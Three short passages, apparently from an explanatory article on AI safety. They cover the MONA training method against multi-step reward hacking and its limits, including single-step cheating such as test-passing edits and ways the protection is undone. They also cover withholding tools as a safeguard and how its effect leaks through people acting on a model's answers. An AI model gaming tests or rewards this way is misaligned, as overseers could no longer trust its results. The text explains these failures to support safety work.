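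These were small environments that the researchers built to contain a trick spread over several steps. MONA doesn't prevent cheating within a single step, such as an edit that makes a test pass immediately. It also loses good strategies that the overseer can't recognize in advance, and somebody has to judge the steps or train a model to do so. An operator could undo MONA's protection by adding later rewards back into the formula. A less obvious way is to let the overseer see how each attempt turned out before approving its steps, because those results would then influence training through the approval.

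The simplest safeguard is to withhold tools that let a system act. Fornasiere and colleagues describe agency as a combination of intelligence, goal-directedness and affordances (the actions available to a system). They argue that removing any one of the three greatly reduces the danger, and that even an intelligent system with strong goals can't affect the world if it can't act. But such a system can still affect the world if people act on its answers. For example, Jackson Greathouse Fall spent money on GPT-4's instructions, although GPT-4 had no access to a bank account.

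Without tools, a model can't book a flight or run the test that would reveal its own mistake, so a person has to. The model still has any goals it learned in training, and an operator can give it tools by downloading a ready-made server that provides them.
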